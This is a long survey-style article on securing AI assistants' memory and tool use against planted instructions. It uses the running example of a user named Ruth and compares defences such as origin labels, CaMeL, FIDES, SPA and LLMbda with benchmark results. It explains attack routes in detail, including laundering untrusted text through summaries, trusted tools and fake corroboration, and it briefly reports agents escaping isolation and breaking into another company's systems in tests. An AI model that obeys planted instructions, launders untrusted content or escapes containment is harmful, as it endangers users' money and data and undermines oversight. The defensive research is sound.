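Better instructions to the summariser help. When the researchers forced the software to keep each claim, it upgraded 55.8% of the unadopted claims. Also telling it to preserve who had said what cut the figure to 9.9%. Storing the label as separate data worked better still. In a test that ran from the original conversation to the final action, stored labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. However, a model first had to pick the message that supported each entry so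 that software could work out the label, and an attacker who misled the model in that choice could still change the label.

Separate data can also disappear. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a deployed system whose merging step rebuilt each entry's data from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any record of origin that wasn't on the list. The system's developers now run an automatic test to check that merging preserves the origin fields.

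### Three ways to launder an entry

Louck studies attackers who hide where an entry came from, which he calls laundering. The simplest way is to get the assistant to summarize their text. For example, the travel company calls itself Ruth's chosen agency in its booking confirmation, and the assistant paraphrases this in a note, which then appears to be the assistant's own work.

An attacker can also pass text to the assistant through a trusted tool. Suppose the company sends Ruth a calendar invitation with the same claim in its description. When the assistant checks her calendar for June, the calendar tool returns text the company wrote.

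The remaining route is false agreement between sources. The company puts its claim on three websites and in an e-mail, and a program that counts sources treats these as four independent sources supporting the claim.

To define the weakness that these routes exploit, let D be a defence that gives each entry x a level of authority, in the order untrusted, agent, trusted. Let τ be any sequence of laundering steps. The defence is malleable if, for some entry and some sequence,

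D(τ(x)) > D(x)

A content screen is malleable in this sense because it may reject "Always book with us" but accept the assistant's paraphrase, "Ruth has a regular agency". A non-malleable defence lets no laundering step raise an entry's authority.

Records of derivation are harder to get around. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) attach to each entry a digital signature and a list of the earlier entries it drew on. They show that the signature alone is not enough, because the assistant did write the laundered summary and its signature is therefore valid. Their software also estimates how strongly each earlier entry influenced the new one. If every link in a chain from an outside source exceeds a threshold, the software treats the final entry as untrusted and doesn't let it justify a sensitive act.

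These estimates can weaken as the assistant rewrites its own notes. In one of Ouyang and Hou's calculations, the first link has a strength of 0.9 and each later link is 30% weaker than the one before. The fifth is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3, the outside source would be missed. A lower threshold catches longer chains but marks more harmless notes as untrusted. Louck adds that an attacker can suppress the estimate, and the entry then counts as trusted by default.

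### What the proofs cover

Louck states three theorems about a simplified model of an assistant that writes, retrieves and acts. The first is that a defence will let some laundered entry cause a consequential act if it judges entries by their content, or by a derivation link that the content can alter. The second is that the modelled assistant is unsafe if the software doesn't fix an entry's origin when it writes the entry. The third is that fixing origins this way is enough to make the modelled assistant safe, provided that an untrusted value gains authority only through independent trusted confirmation or the user's fresh approval.

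A program checked the theorems by going through every state of a model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. The third theorem held in all 3,270 reachable states. To extend this result to larger memories, Louck had the program check that no single step from a safe state leads to an unsafe one, then argued by hand that the reasoning doesn't depend on the number of slots or sessions. He doesn't claim a full machine-checked proof for memories of any size.

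The first theorem follows almost directly from the definition of malleability, since an attacker who can alter the evidence can alter the verdict. The more useful result is that, if the design works as described, an attacker has to break the labelling of channels, enough independent confirmers, or the user's approval channel.

Like Ouyang and Hou's design, Louck's has to determine what a summary came from. It assumes that everything passed into a step affected the result, rather than estimating influence. This accounts for sources that an estimate could miss, but it also spreads the untrusted label widely.

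### A changed bank account

Suppose Ruth owes a guesthouse a 180-euro deposit. She typed the guesthouse's account number into the assistant last year. In May, an e-mail in the guesthouse's name gives a new number, and the memory software shortens the e-mail to "Guesthouse account" and the new digits. In June she tells the assistant, "Pay the guesthouse its deposit."

Louck's software checks the value that makes the act consequential, which here is the account number. It allows the payment if no untrusted entry contributed to that number. Otherwise, it requires either confirmation from two independent trusted parties or Ruth's fresh approval of this exact payment.

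| Account number | What supports it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Ruth typed it in | The assistant pays |
| New | The e-mail | The assistant has to ask Ruth |
| New | The e-mail, a web page and two more e-mails | The assistant has to ask Ruth |
| New | The booking platform's records and her bank's check of the account holder | The assistant pays |
| New | Ruth approves 180 euros to this account | The assistant pays once |

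Two confirmations are independent only if separate organisations provide them and they don't rely on the same underlying data. Ruth's approval is a single-use permission tied to the tool, the account, the amount and the time. If anything changes the payee after she approves, the permission no longer matches and the payment stops. Her approval doesn't show that the account is genuine, so she still has to check a new account number through another channel before approving.

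The false account number also stays in memory throughout. Louck's rule therefore supports the action guarantee but not the memory guarantee.

A payment to the correct account can still be illegitimate. A hidden instruction could lead the assistant to pay the deposit twice, with both payments going to the account Ruth had typed in. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) therefore requires separate authority for the act itself, including any repeat. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) deals with values that come from a trusted source but that the user never chose, as when the assistant takes the wrong payee from Ruth's own list.

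Leaving out part of what Ruth said can do similar damage. She might say, "Pay the guesthouse", and then, "Wait until I've called them." If a summary of the session keeps only the first sentence, the label naming Ruth as its source is still correct, but the AI may pay too soon. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) prevents this by requiring all the user's messages, in their original order, before the software authorises an act.

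### Louck's tests

Louck compared five set-ups on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5-chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scenarios came from 12 areas, such as travel, finance and payroll. The attacker wanted the agent to send money, buy something, change a setting or disclose data. Some attacks used the planted entry as it was, and others laundered it by one of the three routes. Louck also included legitimate tasks that relied on outside information, because a defence could stop every attack by blocking everything.

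| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate acts allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate acts allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Judging content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Tracing derivation | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Flow control within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Louck's origin labels | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

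His defence stopped all 192 attempts on each laundering route, a result statistically consistent with attacks succeeding up to 2% of the time. Judging entries by their content gave no protection against laundered ones.

The comparison favours his design in some respects. He wrote a simplified version of each rival type, and the session-level one assumed that stored memory was clean, so it was bound to miss a poisoned memory. His own defence scored zero largely because it refuses every unconfirmed untrusted value and the test supplied correct labels, which ensured that it would refuse the attacker's value.

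In another experiment, Louck used a language model to judge content at a range of thresholds. It stopped every laundered attack only when it also blocked every legitimate act. At the strictest setting tested that allowed every legitimate act, 25.9% of the attacks succeeded. He also ran his defence on Mem0, a memory product that rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in half of 96 episodes without the defence and in none with it, and both versions allowed 95 of 96 legitimate acts. The labels survived the rewriting because the software kept them in a record outside Mem0.

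When Louck let the attacker control two independent confirmers, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring a third confirmer brought the rate back to zero. Ruth will more often have trouble finding even two. A company can check a payee against its supplier register and its bank, but hardly anyone except the dentist can confirm the dentist's new address. Ruth would have to approve many of these acts herself. Louck hasn't measured how often two independent sources exist in everyday use.

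Louck's guarantee doesn't cover the assistant's answers, which untrusted entries can still influence. He reports that this bias remained high under every defence he tested, including his own. The travel company's false claim couldn't trigger a payment, but the assistant might still recommend the company because of it.

### When every entry becomes untrusted

If an entry that mixes sources always takes the label of the least trusted one, trusted entries soon become rare, a problem computer scientists call label creep. Suppose 10% of the items the assistant handles come from outside, and it writes each note from ten items picked at random. The chance that all ten are trusted is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If it then condenses five such notes into one, the chance that the result is trusted is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A background process that rewrites the whole user model from every recent conversation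 could leave "Ruth is vegetarian" with the same label as an advertisement. The software would then have to ask Ruth about nearly everything or stop using the labels.

Keeping data apart slows the spread of labels from one piece of data to another. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each memory entry separately instead of giving a whole session its worst label, and *APPA* (2026) keeps labels local to each branch of a task. If the assistant researches hotels in one branch and writes to Ruth's sister in another, the text from the hotels doesn't affect the letter's label.

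Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far such separation can go. They tracked secrecy labels, which spread by the same rule as labels for untrusted data, through tasks of 20 tool calls shared among several agents. Labels spread less when there were more agents, when the agents could communicate directly, and when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. Direct links take a lot of work to monitor, since five fully connected agents have ten links and 20 have 190. Even with the ideal layout for each task, labels kept spreading. They conclude that systems also need a way to relabel data deliberately. The simulation used no language model, so it didn't measure how much useful work a real assistant would lose.

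Checking each part of an action separately makes the spread less harmful. If Ruth asks the assistant to summarise a hotel's page and send the summary to her sister, the hotel's text has to go into the body of the message but should never determine the recipient. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) set a separate trust requirement for each field. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions, their system stopped every attack on the three strongest of five models and completed 38 to 46% of the tasks. CaMeL, an earlier design, was equally secure but completed 8 to 16 percentage points fewer. The newer system still left more than half the tasks undone, partly because it has to infer where each value came from, and on 20 real tools it was right only 77.4% of the time.

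Labels would also spread less if each output took only the labels of the inputs the model used to produce it. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates this use from the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier piece of text. In a test with an agent under attack, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels and wrongly removed 3.9% of the necessary ones, averaged over episodes. A rule that blocked consequential calls with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 attack calls.

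Sightline's stated error rate is an average that holds only if new cases resemble those used to set the threshold, and an attacker has a strong incentive to write text that doesn't. The sample of 34 calls is also too small to rule out an error rate of several per cent. Each wrongly removed label causes an untrusted entry to be treated as trusted, so Xu and colleagues accept a small, measured amount of what Louck's rule is meant to exclude. That may be reasonable for a restaurant search, but hardly for a bank transfer.

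Precise tracking also makes mistakes. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared a tracker that follows meaning with labels in the style of FIDES, an earlier system. On 140 harmless cases in which outside text had no influence, the FIDES-style labels raised 94 false alarms and the tracker raised one. But the tracker wrongly flagged all 14 harmless cases in which several sources covered the same topic, while the FIDES-style labels flagged nine.

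Gregory and colleagues call for deliberate relabelling, the step called endorsement in the description of Ruth's memory. Santos-Grueiro limits each endorsement to one value and one purpose. Trusted code extracts a single item, such as a date or a file path, from an untrusted text, checks it, and permits it only in a named field. A date from the dentist's e-mail could then be used to fill in a calendar entry but not to decide whom to pay. In 400 test runs with a coding agent, 231 tasks finished safely and no unauthorised value or act got through. A false value can still pass the check, as it can with Zha and Wang's holding area.

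### What signatures and content credentials add

An origin label records how material reached the assistant. A digital signature can also show who issued the material and whether anyone has changed it since. The issuer computes the signature from the exact content with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the guesthouse signed its e-mails, a stranger using its name couldn't produce a valid signature for the new account number, but a thief who had taken over the guesthouse's system could.

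The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, known as C2PA, publishes a standard for signing images, video, audio and documents. Its Content Credentials are signed records attached to a file, which can state who or what produced it and how it was edited. A credential on a photograph of a guesthouse room could show that the named photographer issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the room looks out on a quiet street. A missing credential also proves little, because many honest publishers don't use them and some programs remove them when copying or converting a file.

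*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that signed material from a known maintainer might justify a less restrictive label, but warns that authentication shouldn't confer trust automatically, because it establishes where material came from and not whether it is correct. If the travel company signed its claim to be Ruth's regular agency, the signature would prove only that the company had made the claim. That would help the assistant attribute the claim to the company, but it would be harmful if the assistant took the signature as proof that the claim was true.

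A signature also stops protecting the content once the assistant paraphrases it. The original signature doesn't match the new words, and a new one from the assistant proves only that the assistant wrote them. The system still has to copy the origin label from the e-mail to the note.

To stop anyone from quietly altering the labels, Louck keeps a log in which later changes can be detected, as do Ouyang and Hou. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, notes that a record nobody can alter is hard to erase when the user asks. A log could hold only a hash, a short code computed from the entry, but anyone could compute the hash for every common diet and see which one matched Ruth's. Adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the entry, would prevent this. The log would still show that Ruth had stored an entry and when she stored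 it.

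## Reading outside material without obeying it

An origin label limits what a stored entry can do, but it doesn't stop the model from following instructions in a web page while reading it. A designer can deal with that by having one model read the page and another decide what to do.

### One model plans and another reads

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the actions, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text instead.

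Suppose Ruth says, "Find out what the guesthouse charges on Friday and e-mail the price to my sister." The privileged model, or planner, writes three steps. First, software fetches the guesthouse's page and stores it as "page". Next, the quarantined model, or reader, gets the page with the question "What is the price for Friday?", and software stores its reply as "price". Finally, software e-mails the contents of "price" to the sister's address in Ruth's contacts. The planner handles only the two names and never sees the page or the reply.

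If the page contains a hidden instruction to book three nights, only the reader sees it. The reader may well obey, but it can't book anything. The worst it can do is return a wrong reply, which then goes to Ruth's sister.

Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) built an early system of this kind in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. Its planner works one step at a time and can see earlier results, except for anything derived from an untrusted source, which a monitor withholds. They prove that an attacker can't influence the sequence of steps. The proof treats the language model as a black box, so it still holds if the model is replaced. However, Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that the system doesn't check the trustworthiness of every value it passes to a tool. A correct step such as "pay the guesthouse" could therefore still use a thief's account number.

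### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds checks on those values. Suppose Ruth says, "Pay the guesthouse its 180-euro deposit. The account number is in its e-mail."

1. The planner reads her request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a short Python program. The program finds the e-mail, has the reader extract the account number, and pays 180 euros to that account.
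2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches to each value a record of where the value came from and who may receive it.
3. A value computed from other values inherits their records. The account number still has the e-mail as its source after the reader has extracted it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy written for that tool. If the payment policy accepts only accounts that Ruth has entered herself, the call fails.

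The first step gives the system what Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, which means that outside data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the program takes but can't add a new one. This doesn't help with a false account number, which only the policy check catches, because the plan was meant to pay the account in the e-mail.

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured the two protections separately by running CaMeL with its policy checks off and on. They used the banking part of AgentDojo, which has 16 user tasks and nine attacks on each. When there was no attack, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs on GPT-5.2 with the checks off and 18 with them on. On MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 of 48 with the checks off and 18 with them on. Among attacked runs that finished, across both models, five of 622 attacks succeeded without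 the checks and none of 588 succeeded with them.

The plan alone stops so many attacks because, in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that the plan never calls. If Ruth asks for a summary of her recent payments, for example, the plan contains no step that sends money.

Two of the five successful attacks exploited a task that told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The planner wrote a loop that took each instruction from the file and called the matching tool. The file's contents then determined which tools the agent called, although the planner had never seen them.

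Garby and colleagues also found faults in CaMeL's tracking. When a program inserts an untrusted value into a fixed piece of text, the result counts as trusted. The software that retries a failed plan runs outside the tracked part of the system. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one yes-or-no answer at a time.

Another gap appears when agents delegate work. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up a database agent, a notification agent and a coordinator, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside address as well. The database agent and the coordinator both treated this text as data. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the notification agent. That agent's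 planner treated the whole request as its user's words and added an e-mail to the outside address.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data between agents on separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is a poor measure of the gap left by protecting each agent separately, because an attacker who knew about that gap could target it. If Ruth's assistant hands a booking to a separate travel agent program, the hotel's text must still be marked as the hotel's when it arrives.

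### FIDES

CaMeL's planner writes its full program before any results come back. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design whose planner chooses one step at a time and can take some results into account.

When a tool returns Ruth's e-mails, software labels each field with how far to trust it and who may read it. The planner's context also has a label, which starts as trusted. FIDES shows the planner any field that would leave this label unchanged and hides the others in named variables. For instance, the planner might see when an e-mail arrived, but only a variable name in place of its text.

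The planner can pass a hidden variable to a tool without reading it, or ask the reader a question about it and get the answer in another variable. If the planner opens the variable itself, the text enters its context, which counts as untrusted from then on, as under Biba's low-water-mark policy.

Software checks each tool call before it runs. A consequential call must come from a trusted context, and information may go only to people its label allows to read it. As in Fan and colleagues' system, each part of a call can have its own requirement, so an e-mail may need a trusted recipient but can still quote a web page.

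The planner sometimes needs information from a hidden text to continue. FIDES can restrict the reader's answer to yes or no, or to one item from a fixed list. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice among n items carries at most log₂ n bits. A choice among eight hotels therefore carries at most three bits, which is too little for an instruction, so a designer may let such an answer influence a consequential step.

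But the number of bits doesn't measure the possible harm. If Ruth wants the assistant to pay the deposit as soon as the guesthouse confirms her room, one false "yes" will make it send 180 euros.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all four parts of AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but left out the restricted answers. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The ordinary agent is a single model that reads everything.

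| Set-up | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, no checks | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Averaged over the four parts, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks. The ordinary agent completed 84% without checks and 42% with the same checks as FIDES, so FIDES recovered some of the tasks lost to the checks. Switching to a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

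Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, after the researchers removed cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. The labels favoured the defence, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A designer of a real assistant doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so they would have to distrust more of them, and the assistant would complete fewer tasks.

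### When the next step depends on the page

Some requests need the same tool calls whatever the outside text contains. "Send my sister the guesthouse's page" is one. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-independent and define them as follows. For each possible state d of the outside data, let S(d) be the set of action sequences that would complete the task. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

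⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅

The symbol ⋂ stands for what all the sets have in common, and ∅ is the empty set. "If the guesthouse is full, try the inn" fails this test, because the right sequence depends on the guesthouse's page.

These data-dependent tasks are the hardest to protect because the planner has to see the page to know what to do next, and a hidden instruction in the page may then redirect it. In AgentDojo, about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks are data-dependent, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. Many of FIDES's failures in banking were deliberate refusals of tasks that required reading a file and acting on its contents.

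A planner can handle the simpler cases by writing all the branches beforehand. For Ruth's request, it could write "If the reader finds no room, ask the inn", so that the guesthouse's page would only select a branch. This doesn't work for "Do whatever the guesthouse's e-mail asks", because nobody can list the branches in advance. In that case, Ruth has asked the assistant to obey the outside text, and the safest response is to show her the proposed actions for approval.

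*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) allows more freedom. The agent may read results and write new code in response, but a type checker has to accept the code before it runs. In ordinary programming, types stop a program from adding a number to a name. Here they also restrict where a value comes from. Ruth's payment tool could accept only values of the type "saved payee", which only her contact list can produce. Code that tried to pay an account number from an e-mail would then fail the check. The same restrictions would apply to any agents the code called.

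Zhou and colleagues report that their system completes more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL. Strict policies still considerably reduce how many tasks it completes. According to Garby and colleagues, it completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks without information-flow policies and 8 with them, compared with 7 for CaMeL.

### Carrying the protection into the next request

Outside text that is kept from the planner during one task might still reach it in a later task, when the assistant looks up what it saved. Suppose Ruth says on Monday, "Find the guesthouse's invoice and keep the details", and on Tuesday, "Pay that invoice." If the assistant adds the saved details to the planner's context on Tuesday, any instructions in them reach the planner too.

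SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, saves each result as a value, its labels, and a description. On Monday, before it could have seen the invoice, the planner writes the description "Payment details from the guesthouse's invoice". On Tuesday it reads only that description, which is enough for it to refer to the right item. SPA restores the value only when the plan runs, and the value keeps its original labels, so a payment rule that requires a trusted account still rejects it.

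SPA's planner writes one complete plan per request in a restricted language with six kinds of step. Before any tool runs, a checker examines every branch of the plan, including actions that depend on an untrusted condition. If the plan fails this check, the request ends without a second attempt, because feedback from failed attempts could become another channel for outside influence.

On AgentDojo, with the small model GPT-5.4-nano, turning on the flow checks reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. Successful attacks fell from 0.4% to none in 949 attempts. About 53% of runs ended because the checker rejected the plan. When Girrens and Wang split the same tasks into conversations of two to five requests, the checks reduced completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. With the checks on, the planner found and reused a saved result in 89.9% of cases where one was available, so hiding the results' contents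 did little to prevent reuse.

The experiment measures the drawbacks of this protection better than its benefits. When the researchers let the planner see the saved values, with the checks off, attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time, compared with 0.3% when it saw only descriptions. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark's attack mainly targets fresh tool results and hardly tests delayed poisoning. Tests such as MemoryDojo, which plant text and follow it through later tasks, would be more informative.

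A tool's supplier can also influence the planner through the tool's description, which the supplier writes and the planner reads to learn what it can do. In one version of SPA, the planner instead describes the tools it would like, and software then matches them to real ones. The match failed in about three quarters of runs, and only 14.1% of tasks succeeded even without the flow checks.

### What the proofs cover

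AgentDojo contains a fixed collection of attacks, so a system that blocks all of them could still fail against a new one. Proofs can cover attacks that nobody has tried, but each proof guarantees only the specific property proved.

| Work | What the proof covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Untrusted data can't change the sequence of steps | The values in those steps, and the answer |
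| Costa and colleagues | Secret data can't flow directly to places that outsiders can observe | What outsiders can infer from which tools the agent calls, and in what order |
| Zhou and colleagues | Whatever the programming language guarantees for accepted programs also holds for the agent | Anything that the types don't express |
| Garby and colleagues | Noninterference for every program in their language, except for whether the program finishes | Endorsed values, wrong labels, and tools outside the language |

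Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property, explicit secrecy, because full noninterference would forbid nearly any publicly visible tool call after the agent had read something secret. CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues report that its designers consider a formal treatment important future work.

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a language that extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language that theorists use to study programs. LLMbda adds operations for sending text to a model, receiving a reply, and copying or clearing a conversation. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. If the model writes new code after reading an untrusted page, everything that code computes is labeled untrusted too.

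Since a model's replies are partly random, the theorem compares probabilities. Run a program with one version of a web page and then with another, and look only at the results labelled trusted. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of those results in the two cases, and let div be the probability that the program never finishes. Then

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

where Δ is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the program always finishes, Δ is zero and the page has no effect on trusted results. If it fails to finish 2% of the time with one version and 4% with the other, Δ is at most 3%. For an assistant written in LLMbda, with Ruth's memory labelled trusted, this would come close to the memory guarantee.

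The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorems, and they apply to the same interpreter that calls the language model. They assume that the developer has labelled the data sources correctly and that these sources are part of the program, which isn't true of a real mail server.

LLMbda also has an operation that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that using it on integrity labels can't weaken the protection of secrets, but it does weaken integrity. In their test agent, Randori, the planner decides what to relabel before any outside text arrives. Ruth doesn't see these decisions, so they don't count as her endorsement.

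Randori first tests its plan in a simulation, where it can fix faults without reading any real outside text. On the banking tasks, with its checks always on, it completed 36 of 48 unattacked runs with GPT-5.2 and 31 of 48 with MiMo-v2.5. The GPT-5.2 result is about twice CaMeL's with the same model and checks on, though the margins of error are wide because there were only 16 different tasks. Without relabelling, the MiMo-v2.5 figure fell to 26.

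Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment following the instructions in a text file, which the attacker had replaced. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers had encountered the same case and excluded it from their threat model. Tracking can show that a payment request came from the file, but not whether the file is the one the user meant.

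### The false price

Suppose Ruth asks only, "What does the guesthouse charge on Friday?" The page lists a price of 95 euros to attract visitors, although the booking service will charge 140. The page also contains a hidden instruction to reserve the room at once. The plan only has steps to fetch the page, extract the price and show it, so the page can't trigger a booking. But Ruth is still told the wrong price, even though the reader correctly extracts 95, the software labels it untrusted and every rule works as intended.

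Hidden instructions can affect answers too. Costa and colleagues give the example of an e-mail that tells the reader to produce an empty summary. They didn't count attacks that only change text as successes, because their policies weren't meant to stop them. This is reasonable for the action guarantee, but it means a benchmark score of zero can't be used to judge the answer guarantee.

SPA can apply its trust rule to what it displays and put a mark in place of any item that fails. If the rule required trusted data, it would remove every price that came from a web page, both the false price of 95 euros and the true ones.

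A designer can do better by limiting what the reader returns. If the reader opens each hotel's page in a separate session and may return only a number, the guesthouse's page can affect one number about the guesthouse but can't insert a sentence about a rival's bedbugs. The assistant can add that the price comes from the guesthouse's own website. When Ruth books, software can check the amount the booking service will charge against her limit of 120 euros, so a false price may waste her time but can't make her pay 140.

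### Training models to resist

Developers also train models to follow the user's instructions and ignore those in outside text. This needs no separate planner, so a model can read a page and react to it freely. But the protection depends on the model behaving as trained, and the training can make its behaviour worse in other ways. *PromptArmor* (2025) excluded trained defences such as SecAlign from its comparison on the grounds that they did poorly on AgentDojo's tasks even without attacks, largely because they had become worse at following instructions. *PromptArmor* presents a competing defence, so that judgement needs independent confirmation.

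Simple changes to the prompt help somewhat. In the same tests, attacks succeeded 54.5% of the time with no defence and 29.9% of the time when software repeated the user's request. PromptArmor, running on GPT-4.1, reduced the rate to zero. But these attacks weren't tailored to each defence, and a real attacker can keep changing the text until an attack succeeds.

Attackers can defeat even recent models by repeatedly rewording their instructions, as Pulipaka and colleagues did to GPT-5.5 with an optimised template. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and elsewhere, reports more generally that attackers have kept getting past models trained to resist them, without much extra effort, and past detectors that look for instructions hidden in data.

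The researchers conjecture that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre makes a slightly weaker claim, that it is very possible nobody will ever fully solve the problem. Both he and the researchers advise putting the limits in the software around the model.

Rewording a web page helps an attacker less against CaMeL or FIDES, because no wording can add a step to a plan that the planner wrote without seeing the page. The attacker has to find a mistake in the tracking, a policy that allows too much, or a user who has told the assistant to do what the page says. The attacker can also target the surrounding software. The researchers cite OpenAI agents that escaped isolation through shared infrastructure during internal tests and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

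Training is still useful for the reader, because it processes hostile text directly. Separating the two models can't prevent a hidden order from making the reader return an empty summary, but a well-trained reader is more likely to ignore that order. It would still report 95 euros, because that is the price on the page.

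## Keeping the user model private while the assistant is online

Separating the planner from the reader limits what the travel company can make the assistant do, but the company may still learn a lot about Ruth. That information can help the company plant false entries in the user model, so keeping the model private also protects its integrity.

Karunanidhi's false entries ranked highest because they used wording from the question. A company that knows Ruth travels by train each June for under 900 euros can guess how she will ask about her next holiday and write its claim in those words. It can also add true details to the claim, which makes her more likely to approve it. If it can read the whole user model, it can find subjects on which the memory holds nothing, where a false entry would have no others to outrank. None of the experiments described so far measured how much a stolen profile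 helps an attacker, but Torres and colleagues' attacker did well using only public e-mail collections as a guide.

### Where the user model can live

The place that stores the user model may differ from the place where a language model reads it, and Ruth has to protect both.

| Place | Who could read the user model there | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Her phone | Anyone who can unlock it, and hostile software running on it | It can run only smaller models |
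| A separate personal data store | Every AI system she lets in, and the store's operator if it holds the keys | It can't control what an AI system does with data it has read |
| The provider's ordinary cloud | The provider, including staff with privileged access | She can't check the provider's promises |
| Attested hardware in a data centre | In principle, nobody else | She has to trust the chips and whoever approves the software |

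Processing data on the phone keeps it away from the provider, and Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* (2025) recommends this wherever possible. Its case study of Recall, a Windows feature that photographs the screen every few seconds and stores the snapshots on the computer, shows that local storage can still expose a lot. The first version reportedly kept a searchable database of nearly everything the user had seen, including messages since deleted. After protests, Microsoft made Recall optional and encrypted the database. In April 2025 the security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that a PIN was enough to open the snapshots after the initial set-up, and that the filter for sensitive data seemed unreliable.

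Companies can also remove the option of local processing. Privacy International reports that Amazon stopped letting Echo owners block their speakers from sending it data, because its new AI features relied on its cloud.

A personal data store separates Ruth's data from any one assistant. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) describes a version in which each person gathers her records from maps, shops and wearable devices in an environment that only she can open by default. The security technologist Bruce Schneier also wants to separate the store from the AI, since protecting data and building models take different skills. He sets six requirements for it:

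- It accepts data from many sources, including what other systems have inferred about her.
- It can supply many AI systems and isn't tied to one.
- It can prove that its data are accurate.
- She can grant, withdraw and audit access in detail.
- It resists attempts to change the data as well as attempts to read them.
- She can use it without security training.

Schneier works on such a design at the company Inrupt, so he has a stake in the idea. Other researchers have proposed a Human Context Protocol, a neutral interface through which different AI systems could request this kind of data.

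The requirements are sensible, but some are hard to combine. Attackers can plant entries through any source that feeds the store, so it needs the same write controls and origin labels as any other memory. A bank can sign a statement to prove it is accurate, but nobody can certify that Ruth prefers trains. Once an assistant has read her 900-euro limit, whoever runs the assistant may have it too.

### Why the cloud has to see the data

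Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a messaging company can carry encrypted messages it can't read, but a large model needs the unencrypted request to answer it. In an ordinary cloud service, outsiders generally can't verify a promise not to log requests, a software update may start logging them by accident, and administrators dealing with an outage often have access to almost everything. A court order may also reach whatever the provider keeps. Apple was introducing its own alternative, but these points don't depend on its product.

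Cryptographers can compute on encrypted data, or divide a computation among several companies so that none of them sees the input. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a security audit of a Google system, describes both techniques as impractical here. Running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these techniques can handle, so for now some chip has to process Ruth's data in readable form.

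A trusted execution environment, or TEE, limits who else can read the user's data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines Intel processors with Nvidia's AI chips. The Intel processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host operating system never has. The system also encrypts the connections to the Nvidia chips and between them.

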